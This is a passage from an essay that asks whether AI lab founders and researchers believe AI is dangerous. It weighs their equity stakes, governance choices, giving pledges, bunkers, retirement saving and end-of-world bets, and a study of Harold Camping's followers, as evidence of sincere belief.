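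| 4 December 2026 | $114.44 a share | about $27 billion |

The founders still hold nearly all of this wealth as shares. When Anthropic listed, each founder sold about 3.4 million shares for roughly $280 million and kept around 240 million shares, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*. The offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion "fully diluted", according to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. That figure is higher than the $1.1 trillion for shares already issued because it includes shares that don't exist yet but that employees and lenders have the right to receive.

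These sums don't show that the founders were greedy in 2021, because the founders could not have known that a chatbot would set off an investment boom. OpenAI's equity also rose enormously, so a fair estimate of what they gained by leaving would subtract what they would have earned by staying.

The early risk of founding a lab does not prove that its founders believe AI is dangerous, though their defenders sometimes treat it as proof. Founders often take such risks for other reasons. Mistral's founders left Google DeepMind and Meta in 2023 to start an AI company in Paris, and they did not present it as a defence against catastrophe. If people who are relaxed about AI leave good jobs to found labs about as often as people who fear it, then founding a lab is almost no evidence of whether a person fears it.

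### Sutskever and the stake he kept

Sutskever's reasons for leaving OpenAI are less clear than the name of his new company, Safe Superintelligence, suggests. In 2023 he wrote memos to OpenAI's independent directors accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and recommended firing him. The board fired Altman that November, but a staff revolt brought him back within days. Sutskever lost most of his influence and resigned the following May. In his farewell post, reproduced in Fortune (2024), he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial" under Altman and the other leaders.

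It is hard to take both documents at face value. The post may have been a courtesy, or the memos may have been mainly about Altman's honesty as a manager and not about extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, who had taught Sutskever, told Bloomberg that Sutskever had wanted OpenAI to spend significant resources on safety and that Altman had not. Sutskever gave a different reason for leaving when lawyers questioned him under oath in October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. "Ultimately, I had a big new vision," he said, according to Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*, "and it felt more suitable for a new company." He would say only that SSI was doing "a new and different kind of research". Amodei gave Fridman a very similar explanation. Both men described an idea they wanted to pursue rather than a danger they could no longer bear to be part of.

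Trying to remove Altman was the riskier act, and it greatly damaged Sutskever's position, but he seems to have expected little personal loss. He testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly about the removal. When asked, he also said that during the weekend after the firing he had not worried about losing his OpenAI equity.

Sutskever's lawyer had earlier stopped him from saying what his OpenAI equity was worth. At trial on 11 May 2026, he confirmed to Musk's lawyer that he still owned about $7 billion of the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026). The stake had been worth about $5 billion the previous November, according to a trial report carried by the radio station 97.9 WEVE. He had therefore gained about $2 billion in six months from his stake in a company he was competing with.

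That stake makes SSI much weaker evidence of sacrifice. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he expected to lose most of what his family owned, while Sutskever would have remained a billionaire even if SSI had failed completely. But the stake also weakens the accusation of greed, because someone with billions has less reason to start a company for the money.

SSI was never much of a financial gamble. Three months after Sutskever founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, investors put in $1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). Calcalist put the valuation at $32 billion in 2025. At that valuation, a 10 percent share would be worth $3.2 billion, though Sutskever has not disclosed how much he owns. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia bought what Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026) calls a substantial stake,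 for a reported $5 billion. The companies did not publish a price, so the $32 billion valuation may well be out of date.

The Anthropic founders' departure in 2021 was the bigger financial risk of the two. They had much less reason to expect this much money than someone leaving in 2024, when investors were competing to fund famous AI researchers.

### Evidence that could separate the motives

Founding a lab is weak evidence that the founder believes AI is dangerous. How the founder chooses to run it can be stronger evidence, because some choices would be strange for a person who cared only about profit. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 10 percent of senior researchers who fear AI found a lab, as do 8 percent of those who don't fear it. The likelihood ratio is 1.25. Now suppose that 4 percent of the first group and 0.5 percent of the second would found a lab and also give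 outsiders the power to stop it from releasing a dangerous model. The ratio for doing both is 8.

Anthropic's founders accepted a limit on their control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of its board. Founders who wanted only to get rich would have had little reason to accept such a trust. The company is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' interests against those of other people and a stated public purpose.

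But the limit is not very tight, because the seven founders also control 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. Mowshowitz (2026), who takes extinction risk very seriously, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. The founders could reasonably reply that they need control to resist investors who want them to go faster, but founders who simply liked power would want the same arrangement.

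Anthropic's founders hold ordinary shares, so there is no limit on what they can earn, whereas OpenAI's early staff held units with capped profits. The founders divided their shares almost equally, which Quiroz-Gutierrez calls unusual for Silicon Valley. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, describes a policy of equal pay among them. Amodei could probably have claimed a larger share as chief executive. The fact that he didn't is some evidence against personal greed, but it isn't evidence that he fears AI.

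Giving up sales for safety would be better evidence. According to Amodei, Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and captured the market. The delay is probably the best single piece of evidence for the founders' sincerity, because a company that wanted only money would have been eager to release. But its expected cost was smaller than it looks now, since hardly anyone foresaw how popular chatbots would be.

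More recent evidence is mixed. Anthropic delayed training its next model in November 2026, but that was a company decision, and the founders' personal share of the cost is hard to estimate. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic's prospectus played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A prospectus is written to attract investors, so Anthropic may have toned down the danger because investors dislike hearing about extinction. That would be evidence against the theory that talk of extinction is a sales pitch.

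Anthropic has reportedly begun asking job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). One candidate admitted that they would not be happy. The answers are weak evidence of what candidates believe, because candidates give up nothing by answering and some pay thousands of dollars for coaching. The founders have far more to lose from such a decision than any candidate, and they could give much stronger evidence of their motives by committing in advance to the conditions under which they would make it.

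Sutskever made a simpler promise when he announced SSI. Associated Press' *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"* reported him saying that the company's only goal was safe superintelligence and that product cycles would not distract it. SSI still had no revenue in July 2026, by which time most founders who wanted to make money would have tried to sell something. Yet Sutskever has given up little by keeping the promise, because SSI's valuation rose more than sixfold in about a year without a product. He would lose more if investors lost patience. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that the company might be about to reveal a product. Releasing one would remove the main thing that distinguishes SSI from an ordinary AI start-up, though it would not prove that he had been insincere.

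### The pledge to give away 80 percent

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away most of their fortunes. Amodei announced the pledge in January 2026, in an essay on the dangers of AI. The company repeated it in its October share filing, writing that each founder has pledged "80% of their personal equity in Anthropic to philanthropic causes" (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). At the offering price, the pledged shares were worth $112 billion.

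The founders are free to change their minds. Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in the filing, and Canelakes reports that the timing, amounts and recipients are undecided. Other rich people have often failed to keep similar promises. Signers of the Giving Pledge, which began in 2010, promise to give away at least half their wealth, but only 36 percent of the original signers who have since died had done so.

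As far as the public record shows, the founders have so far handed over only a small part of what they pledged. Amodei has put 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity, according to Lichtenberg. The donor permanently gives up ownership but can still recommend where the money goes, and no rule requires the fund to pay anything out in a given year. The shares were worth about $380 million at the offering price, a little over 2 percent of what his pledge would require.

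A lock-up prevents the founders from selling most of their shares for up to a year after the listing, which partly excuses the delay. But it doesn't stop them from donating the $280 million that each of them has already received from selling shares, or from signing a binding contract to donate the rest later.

If the founders keep their pledge to give away 80 percent of their shares, it will be strong evidence that they did not want the money mainly for themselves. It would still be a much smaller hardship than the percentage suggests, because each founder would have about $4 billion left at the offering price. It is hard to think of anything except influence that a person could buy with $20 billion and not with $4 billion. The common assumption that people care about percentage changes in wealth therefore overstates how close the founders' sacrifice would be to that of Kokotajlo, who risked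 about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

The founders would keep their influence over Anthropic even after honouring the pledge in full. Sataua points out that a founder needs to keep only 2 percent of the shares they had at the listing to have a say in how the founders' controlling votes are cast. A founder who cared more about power than money could therefore honour the pledge without giving up what mattered most to them.

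The pledge is even weaker evidence of belief in AI risk. Amodei's stated reason was that AI could concentrate wealth to a degree that "will break society". Someone certain that AI will never escape human control could still worry about that, since the better AI works, the richer its owners are likely to become. Founders who thought a catastrophe was possible would find the promise slightly easier to make, because money they could spend in twenty years is worth less to them if they may not live that long.

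Founders who see a serious chance of an AI catastrophe within a few years would also have more reason to give early, because donations to alignment research can't help afterward. Large gifts to such research as soon as the lock-up allows would be better evidence that the founders believe AI is dangerous than the 80 percent figure is. Gifts spread over several decades, or spent mostly on poverty and disease, would be generous but would show little about whether the founders fear AI.

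### A safer lab or another competitor

Founding a lab was a reasonable choice in 2021 for someone who feared advanced AI and had lost confidence in OpenAI, because there were few good alternatives. Universities could not afford to train the largest models, so moving to one would have meant studying the danger less directly. Staying at OpenAI would have meant following someone else's plan. A new lab gave the founders models to study and some influence over how the industry behaved. Their use of the lab partly supports the view that they believed AI was dangerous. Olah, who owns as much of the company as its chief executive, leads research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. That work had no obvious commercial value in 2021.

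Critics answer that the founders joined the race they warn about and sped it up. OpenAI's founders presented it in 2015 as a safer alternative to DeepMind. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI to develop AI more safely, and Sutskever did the same three years after them. Each group distrusted the people already building AI, and both departures created well-funded competitors. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, and SSI says Nvidia's money will let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year.

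The criticism is most damaging where a founder's warning and business plan concern the same thing. In September, Amodei's first reason for slowing down was that AI is building the next generation of AI. On Mowshowitz's reading of the share filing, Anthropic has made the same process the core of its plan and warns investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. The usual defence is that others will do it anyway. Even if that is right, the plan is not evidence that a founder fears AI, because a person with no such fear would have the same plan.

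All of this is a better argument against the founders' judgment than against their sincerity. People who honestly feared a race could have made it worse by mistake, or because they overrated their own ability to win it safely. Their response to a chance to slow the race by giving something up would be more revealing. One such chance came in November 2023, when OpenAI's directors discussed merging with Anthropic in the days after the board fired Altman. A merger would have removed one competitor from the race. Sutskever, a board member, testified that he was "very unhappy" about the idea, and the talks soon ended when Anthropic raised practical obstacles. The only reason he gave in the reported testimony was "I just didn't want to," though he may have doubted that Anthropic's leaders would be any safer.

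## Private precautions

An act that nobody else was meant to see could be the best evidence of what an insider believes. Coxon knew that the public would hear about his resignation, and Anthropic's founders knew the same about their pledge. A researcher who secretly builds a shelter or stops saving for old age gets no admiration for it, and so has little reason to do either without believing that AI is dangerous.

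A secret precaution gives others no evidence until someone reveals it. Sometimes a colleague leaks it. More often the person describes it to a journalist, and the public then has only that person's word, which is weaker evidence than the act itself. Reporters rarely check financial records, such as pension accounts, to confirm the claim. Most of the reported precautions have other weaknesses as evidence. Some people only talked about taking them, some were preparing for several dangers at once, and some of the most committed have never worked at a leading lab.

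### Bunkers and supplies

The best-known case is a remark Ilya Sutskever made in the summer of 2023, when he was OpenAI's chief scientist. The journalist Karen Hao reported it in her book *Empire of AI* and in an *Atlantic* article adapted from it, which drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, Sutskever was explaining his plans to a group of new researchers and began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker". One of them interrupted to ask what he meant, and he replied, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," adding that going into it would be optional.

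Hao's source for the exchange is one researcher who was in the room. Two other people confirmed to her that Sutskever commonly mentioned such a bunker, which makes a misheard joke unlikely. For *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) asked OpenAI and Sutskever for comment outside normal working hours and got no reply. Neither their article nor the extracts from Hao's say that OpenAI ever built a bunker or spent anything on one.

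Sutskever's reason for the bunker was that he expected governments all over the world to want the technology badly, and thought its core scientists would need protection. He feared what people would do to get hold of AGI, and he could have feared that even if he thought AGI itself would be perfectly obedient. A bunker would also offer little protection from an AGI that tried to kill everyone. The remark is therefore good evidence that he expected AGI soon and thought it would be enormously valuable, but much weaker evidence that he believed AI itself was dangerous. Hao's other sources do describe him at the time as both more excited and more afraid than ever.

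He was also speaking to recruits, and telling them that governments may come after them is a flattering way to describe their new job. But he did not say it to the press, and he gained nothing obvious by repeating it to people who already worked with him. On balance, the remark is stronger evidence than a public warning would be that he believed AGI was important. It is not evidence of personal sacrifice, because OpenAI would have paid.

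In 2016, when OpenAI was less than a year old, Sam Altman told people from a start-up called Shyp that he prepared for survival as a hobby. He owned guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water and Israeli army gas masks, and had a large piece of land in Big Sur, on the Californian coast, that he could fly to (SFist 2016, reproducing a passage from his *New Yorker* profile).

He named three dangers: a synthetic virus, "A.I. that attacks us" and nuclear war over scarce resources. He explained the virus at length; it had worried him since a Dutch laboratory made a bird-flu virus much more contagious. His supplies fit the virus and the war much better than they fit AI. Potassium iodide protects the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine, and gas masks filter contaminated air. Yet *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* (Harrison Dupré, 2025) presents the same stockpile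 as preparation for "AI-inflicted armageddon" and leaves out the virus and the war.

The stockpile would have cost a rich man very little, and the land is pleasant to own anyway. Wealthy people who do not warn about AI make similar preparations. Harrison Dupré mentions Mark Zuckerberg's roughly 5,000-square-foot underground shelter in Hawaii and Peter Thiel's property in New Zealand. If rich sceptics stockpile about as often as rich believers, a stockpile is almost no evidence that its owner believes AI is dangerous. Even after all her interviews, Hao said in Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* that it was really hard to tell whether Altman believes these ideas or finds them politically useful.

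### Reports from 2026

The most relevant recent report is The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026), which says that some Anthropic employees were scouting remote properties for private refuges in September and that some had laptop stickers reading "There is no going back to normal". It is also the least detailed report, with no names, numbers or locations. It cites *The Wall Street Journal* for a nearby claim but gives no source for this one. The headline describes tech workers buying bunkers, but the text describes people looking for land.

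If true, it would be better evidence than anything Altman or Sutskever said, because these are current insiders who do not seem to have sought publicity. But looking at land takes little commitment, and plans for refuges often go no further. According to the same article, foundations linked to FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange whose founder invested in Anthropic, discussed buying the island nation of Nauru as a refuge in case a disaster killed most of humanity, but they never bought it.

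The most detailed account of somebody building a shelter is an older *Business Insider* article by Rob Price, which Huxiu reposted in Chinese in October 2026 as *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光*. "Henry", a researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area, put the chance of AI threatening all human life within a few years at about 50 percent. He had sworn off dating to focus on his work, and gave a third of his income to AI safety nonprofits. He was also planning to turn an indoor grow tent into a shelter against engineered germs. Several layers of high-grade filters would cover the air intake, and a fan would keep the pressure inside slightly higher than outside so that unfiltered air could not leak in. He expected to spend less than $10,000, including three years of food. He later decided to buy land in California and build something more permanent.

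Henry's case comes closest to a precaution taken without an audience. He gave the interview under a pseudonym, so he could not win admiration from strangers, and he gave away a large part of his income every year. A shelter against germs would make sense to someone worried about bioterrorism without AI, but the donations would not. However, he worked at a small safety lab rather than a company building the most advanced models, so his sincerity is little evidence that people at those companies are sincere.

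Some people have also started businesses around these fears. Huxiu's repost describes Ulrik Horn's company Fonix, which had taken advance orders for ready-made shelters at $39,000. Holistic News' *Are They Warning Us, or Selling Fear?* asks whether the new preppers are warning people or profiting from their fear. The question is fair for someone who sells shelters, but a buyer who pays $39,000 for one has no such financial motive.

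### Retirement saving

Saving is a more promising place to look for private conviction, since nearly everyone has to decide how much to save and few people discuss it. Most public reports describe doubts. In the post announcing his departure from OpenAI, Steven Adler wrote that when he thought about where to raise a future family, or how much to save for retirement, he wondered, "Will humanity even make it to that point?" (Nolan). He did not say that he was saving less.

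According to Huxiu, Daniel Kokotajlo said that each year he had less money than the year before. Running down savings is an act, and in a former insider it could be evidence of a belief that AI is dangerous. But he had also left OpenAI for nonprofit work, and people whose income drops often spend more than they earn. If he still holds his OpenAI units, which have risen greatly in value, he must have meant his other money.

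The clearest statement comes from Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. "I do not save for retirement right now," he said on a podcast in 2026, and he put the chance that humanity has less than a decade left at more than 50 percent. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) emphasizes that for ten years he has not paid into the 401(k) he opened at Google. His statement that he does not save is stronger evidence than the account, because he left Google in 2014 and Americans generally cannot pay into a former employer's 401(k). The same would be true of almost anyone who had left when he did.

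Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has also questioned whether saving for retirement is worthwhile. Both men lead nonprofits focused on AI risk, so neither is a lab insider. Nobody seriously accuses them of promoting AI company shares, and their habits cannot settle whether a well-paid engineer at Anthropic means what they say.

People may also stop saving for retirement because they are optimistic about AI. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, tells people not to bother saving because he expects AI and robots to end scarcity. "It won't matter," he said on a podcast, as quoted by Fortune. One person in Huxiu's article wanted to spend their retirement savings because the world would be so different by the time they were 60, but that difference could be good or bad. Huxiu also repeats a rumour that young AI researchers have taken up smoking because they expect AI to cure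 cancer. A decision not to save is therefore evidence that someone expects AI to change the world radically, but it does not show whether they expect to survive the change.

### What a believer should save

A standard calculation from economics shows that a moderate fear of catastrophe should have little effect on how much someone saves for retirement. Insiders who pay into a pension may therefore still have such a fear, although their critics often assume that anyone who pays into one cannot really expect a catastrophe.

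Suppose a person's adult life has two equal periods, work and retirement. They earn all their income in the first and live on their savings in the second, which they reach with probability *q*. If they save a share *s* of their income, they have 1 − *s* to spend while working and *s* afterwards. As before, suppose that people care about percentage changes in what they have, which economists express with a logarithm. The person then chooses *s* to make this sum as large as possible:

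ln(1 − *s*) + *q* × ln(*s*)

At the best choice, moving one more dollar from work to retirement gains nothing. The last dollar spent during work is worth 1/(1 − *s*) and the last dollar saved is worth *q*/*s*, so the two must be equal, which gives

*s* = *q*/(1 + *q*)

Interest makes no difference to the answer, because it multiplies whatever the person has saved by the same factor.

| Chance of extinction before retirement | *q* | Share of income saved |
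|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 47.4% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 33.3% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 9.1% |

Saving half of one's income is unrealistic, and the figure comes from assuming that retirement lasts as long as work, but only the proportions matter here. Someone who believes there is a 10 percent chance of extinction should save about 5 percent less than someone who believes there is none. That means paying about $19,000 a year into a pension instead of $20,000. No outsider could spot that difference, and many careful people would not bother to make the adjustment. A normal pension therefore does not show that Hubinger, or anyone else whose estimate is near 10 percent, doesn't believe that estimate.

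Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50 percent should still save two-thirds of the normal amount. To justify cutting savings to a tenth of normal, they would have to put the chance at about 95 percent, and only someone certain of extinction should save nothing. Soares put the chance at more than 50 percent for the next ten years, and his estimate for the decades before he retires is presumably higher. Even so, he probably has other reasons for his decision too. He may think that money will mean little to any survivors, or prefer to spend it on preventing the catastrophe.

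Fear of AI can even be a reason to save more. Many insiders expect AI to take over most paid work, including their own, before it threatens anyone's life. Suppose a researcher expects to earn half as much in the second period as in the first. With no danger of extinction, the same method gives a saving rate of 25 percent. If the researcher instead expects AI to eliminate that later income and sees a 10 percent chance of extinction, the rate rises to 47.4 percent. To anyone who saw the bank statements, the researcher would seem very confident about the future.

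### Betting on the end of the world

Some academics have questioned whether people who predict an AI catastrophe act as if they believe it. The economist Tyler Cowen argues that people who expect AI to wreck the world should bet on it in the markets, for example by shorting AI companies' shares (borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less) or by buying investments that gain when prices swing wildly. The psychologist Paul Bloom described a computer science professor who told a festival audience that AI had a 99 percent chance of wiping out humanity within ten years or so. When Bloom asked him afterwards whether he saved for retirement or for his children's education, the professor dodged the question. Bloom suspected that the professor's views had no effect on how he lived.

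The short selling Cowen proposes is hard to time. A person who sells $10,000 of AI shares short in 2026 owes $20,000 if the price doubles, and AI might well be very profitable before it destroyed the world. The short seller could be ruined in 2029 even if the disaster came in 2032. If AI killed everyone, the winnings would be worthless. Short selling makes sense only for people who expect a disaster that lowers share prices while there is still time to spend the winnings. Lab insiders face a further obstacle, because companies usually forbid their staff to bet against the company's shares.

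Bryan Caplan, another economist, paid first because someone who bets on the end of the world cannot collect after it happens. Caplan (2017) gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI beyond human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface at that point. If Yudkowsky is right, he has the use of the money in the meantime.

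The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, and the difference is small. Doubling in thirteen years works out to 5.5 percent a year above inflation, and Caplan described the bet as mainly a wager that real interest rates would stay below that. Another reader pointed out that the sum was trivial next to either man's income. Yudkowsky added that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance". He had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, while Caplan had a perfect record, and he half-jokingly wanted Caplan's luck on the side of human survival. He conceded that people might still draw conclusions from his feeling that surviving until 2030 was the most he could reasonably ask for.

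The bet has a deeper weakness as a test, which is that a pessimist with savings can usually do better by spending them. Suppose someone who fears AI has $100 in an account that earns 2 percent above inflation. If they spend it and the world survives, they will have $129 less in 2030, in today's money. If they spend Caplan's $100 instead, they will have $200 less. If the world ends, they lose nothing either way. Spending the savings is better however frightened they are, so refusing the bet doesn't show a lack of conviction. The bet is worthwhile only for people who have no cheaper source of money or whose savings earn more than 5.5 percent above inflation, and they might accept it without any fear of AI.

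In 2026 Greg Colburn took a harsher version of the bet. He accepted $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world still exists at the start of 2030. The interest is at least about 19 percent a year. There is no good financial reason to borrow at that rate, so he was presumably making a point. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) says nobody else had offered to match Yudkowsky's bet in nine years. He adds that he has never met a believer who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years, and that believers obviously would if they took their own view seriously.

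Whether people who fear AI would borrow depends on how likely they think a catastrophe is. At 3.5 percent a year above inflation, a debt doubles in twenty years. A person with a steady income who gives humanity even odds of lasting that long has no reason to borrow, because each dollar borrowed now brings a 50 percent chance of having to repay two. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe within twenty years at 10 percent should prefer to save. Caplan's argument does work against Bloom's professor, who puts it at 99 percent and so ought to borrow nearly all he can. But the professor might not spend the money on pleasure. Soares says he does everything he can to stop the catastrophe. He cites C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay on living with the atomic bomb, in which Lewis preferred that people be at ordinary pursuits such as tennis when the bomb came, instead of cowering. Soares would like them to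 be lobbying their governments. A person with that attitude would borrow, if at all, to pay for the lobbying.

People who believe AI is dangerous also have a social reason to live normally. Anyone trying to persuade officials to take AI seriously will do worse if they seem eccentric, for example because they have cashed in their pension to stockpile food. Sincere believers therefore have a reason to avoid the behaviour that critics demand as proof. This argument is convenient for people who would rather change nothing, but it doesn't excuse them from taking precautions that nobody else can see.

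A bet on something that happens before the end of the world avoids most of these difficulties. Holden Karnofsky, a long-standing funder of work on AI safety, has bet Caplan $5,000 that AI will transform the world economy by the end of 2044. Caplan explains in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky expects dramatic change but is undecided about whether it will be good or bad. In many of the scenarios where Karnofsky wins, both men can expect to be alive to settle the bet. But the bet is evidence only that Karnofsky believes AI will be powerful, which Musk also believes.

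### The followers of Harold Camping

Economists once tested in private whether people who predicted the end of the world meant it. Harold Camping, the president of the American Christian network Family Radio, announced that the Rapture would take place on 21 May 2011. He said God would take the saved to heaven, and everyone else would suffer on Earth until 21 October, when God would destroy it. Family Radio spent tens of millions of dollars advertising the date. A believer would expect money to be useless to them from 21 May onwards, whether or not they were saved.

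Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues saw that this made the belief measurable (*The Economics of Faith*, 2012; a later version with the same title appeared in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2016). On two Sundays in May 2011, they set up a table outside Camping's Bible study in Alameda, California, and asked people leaving it to take a survey. For comparison, they recruited Seventh-day Adventists outside a church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect a Judgment Day, but they do not claim to know when it will come.

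Each person received $5 in cash for taking part and then chose between another $5 that day, by cheque, and a larger sum by a cheque dated four weeks later, after the predicted Rapture. A sheet showed fifty balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500, and participants circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 now. The researchers then tossed coins to decide whether the choice would count. If it did, they drew a ball from a bag. If the participant had circled the amount on that ball, they were paid that amount in four weeks. Otherwise, they got $5 at once.

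The answers did not affect which ball was drawn, only what the participant received for it, so participants did best by circling exactly the amounts they preferred. They answered privately, and the researchers promised not to publish individual answers or collect names. Someone who only professed the belief to please friends or the congregation therefore had good reason to circle nearly all the amounts, since leaving them blank would impress no one. Circling everything above $5 would win a participant $79 on average if the choice counted.

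The researchers surveyed 27 people at Camping's meetings and 29 Adventists. They excluded from the first group a mother and daughter who had discussed their answers and two people who turned out to be onlookers. Of the remaining 23, all but one preferred $5 immediately to any later sum up to $500. The exception wanted at least $200 to wait. The typical Adventist would wait for $7, and the average amount required was about $20.

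Those answers imply a very strong belief. Half the Adventists would wait four weeks if they got $7 or less instead of $5, so a delay of that length, without a Rapture, reduces the value of money to roughly 5/7, or 71 percent. If Camping's followers were equally patient, a person who would only just accept $500 later in place of $5 now must have thought the chance of an ordinary June was at most

5 / (0.71 × 500) = 1.4 percent

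They were therefore at least 98.6 percent sure of the Rapture. The researchers also varied the chance that refusing the later money would cost people anything. For some people the choice counted if one coin came up heads, a 50 percent chance, and for others only if four did, a 6 percent chance. Camping's followers turned down the later money just as firmly when their choice was much more likely to count. Marginal Revolution's *The demand for religious beliefs and the economics of faith* (2016), a post on the blog that Cowen co-founded, concluded that such groups "really mean it", at least in an experiment.

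The study has limits. About half of those approached declined after reading the consent form, and some of the strictest believers refused because the game resembled gambling or work on the Sabbath. The sums were also small because ethics rules kept the researchers from offering amounts large enough to look coercive, so nobody knows whether the same people would have turned down $50,000. Some may have refused the later money as an act of devotion, because circling $500 meant planning for God not to come. The Adventists' answers at least make it unlikely that people misunderstood the game or doubted the cheques would be good.

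Nothing happened on 21 May. Members of an online forum devoted to the prophecy moved the predicted hour to midnight in Jerusalem, then allowed for daylight saving time, and kept choosing new dates until Camping declared on 23 May that a "spiritual judgment" had taken place. The prophecy was completely wrong, even though people who believed it had passed about as strict a test of sincerity as economists know how to set.

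### A similar test for lab staff

Nobody has published an experiment of this kind on AI researchers. It would be much harder to run, because Camping's followers were certain of a date at most two weeks away, while insiders give probabilities spread over years. If someone puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent over a decade, and the danger is constant, their estimate for the next four weeks is below a tenth of 1 percent, which is too small to detect from a choice between money now and money next month.

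The payments would have to be years away, and even then the effect would be small. Suppose an employee with no fear of AI would be equally happy with $1,000 today or $1,500 in ten years. If they believed there was a 10 percent chance of extinction before the later payment, they should ask for $1,667 instead, and for $3,000 if they believed the chance was 50 percent. Differences in people's patience affect their answers by far more than the gap between $1,500 and $1,667. If answers typically varied by about half for reasons unrelated to AI, researchers would need around 360 believers and 360 others to detect a 10 percent fear reliably by the usual statistical standards, but fewer than ten of each to detect a 50 percent fear. Researchers could probably use this method to identify people who think like Soares, but they would struggle to tell Hubinger from someone who thinks AI is harmless.

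The comparison group would have to resemble lab staff in age, income and profession, so software engineers at companies that pay well but do not build advanced models would probably suit. The sums would have to matter to people who may receive over $1 million a year in shares, and participants would have to trust that they would still be paid in 2036. The answers would have to stay hidden from employers and colleagues, because staff could otherwise adjust them to appear suitably worried or calm.

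Even a perfect version of this test would have the same ambiguity as pension decisions. An engineer who expects AI to make everyone rich will ask for a lot of money later in exchange for $1,000 now, just as one who fears extinction would. An engineer who expects to lose their job will settle for less, and might do so despite a real fear of extinction. To separate these motives, the researchers would have to ask each person what money will be worth to them in ten years if humanity survives, and trust the answer.

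## Status, money and influence gained afterwards

A public sacrifice, unlike a private precaution, can bring a person readers, allies, invitations and sometimes a fortune. These gains reduce the person's net loss, and if the person could count on them when choosing to act, the act is weaker evidence of belief. Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner and Coxon all became much better known after they left their labs. How much this weakens their acts as evidence depends on how much of it they could have expected.

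### Attention

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Leike's posts on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views on X. Sharma's letter drew about 1 million in its first two days in February 2026. Coxon's post had over 115 million by the day after he published it, according to Axios. That is about 19 times Leike's figure and more than 100 times Sharma's. Some people will have viewed the post more than once, so fewer than 115 million people saw it, but the differences are too large for this to matter.

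The three men's standing does not explain that order. Leike had led a well-known team and Sharma had run a research group, whereas Coxon was 27 and had been at Anthropic for four months. Lichtenberg considers Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's and attributes their different reach mainly to timing. American opinion had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, so by September a warning about AI companies reached a public already angry with them. He also describes availability cascades, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep seeing it, and so pass it on. An accident, such as which accounts repeat a post first, can start one. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he is right.

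Coxon wanted an audience. The AI researcher Lambert (2026) reports in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that Coxon arranged an exclusive story with *The Wall Street Journal* before he posted. Lambert also suspects, without offering proof, that Coxon asked advocacy groups to share the post. An interview with Kokotajlo on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day, which made it all look like a planned campaign. Lambert thinks extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he still believes that Coxon acted in good faith and that nobody, including Coxon, knew how far the post would spread.

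A reward that was unlikely when the insider acted does little to weaken the evidence, even if it turns out to be large. In the hypothetical resignation above, a researcher who doesn't believe AI is dangerous would lose $1.5 million by leaving. If this researcher values worldwide fame at $5 million but, judging by earlier resignations, has a one-in-a-hundred chance of it, fame adds only $50,000 to the expected rewards of leaving, and the researcher would still stay.

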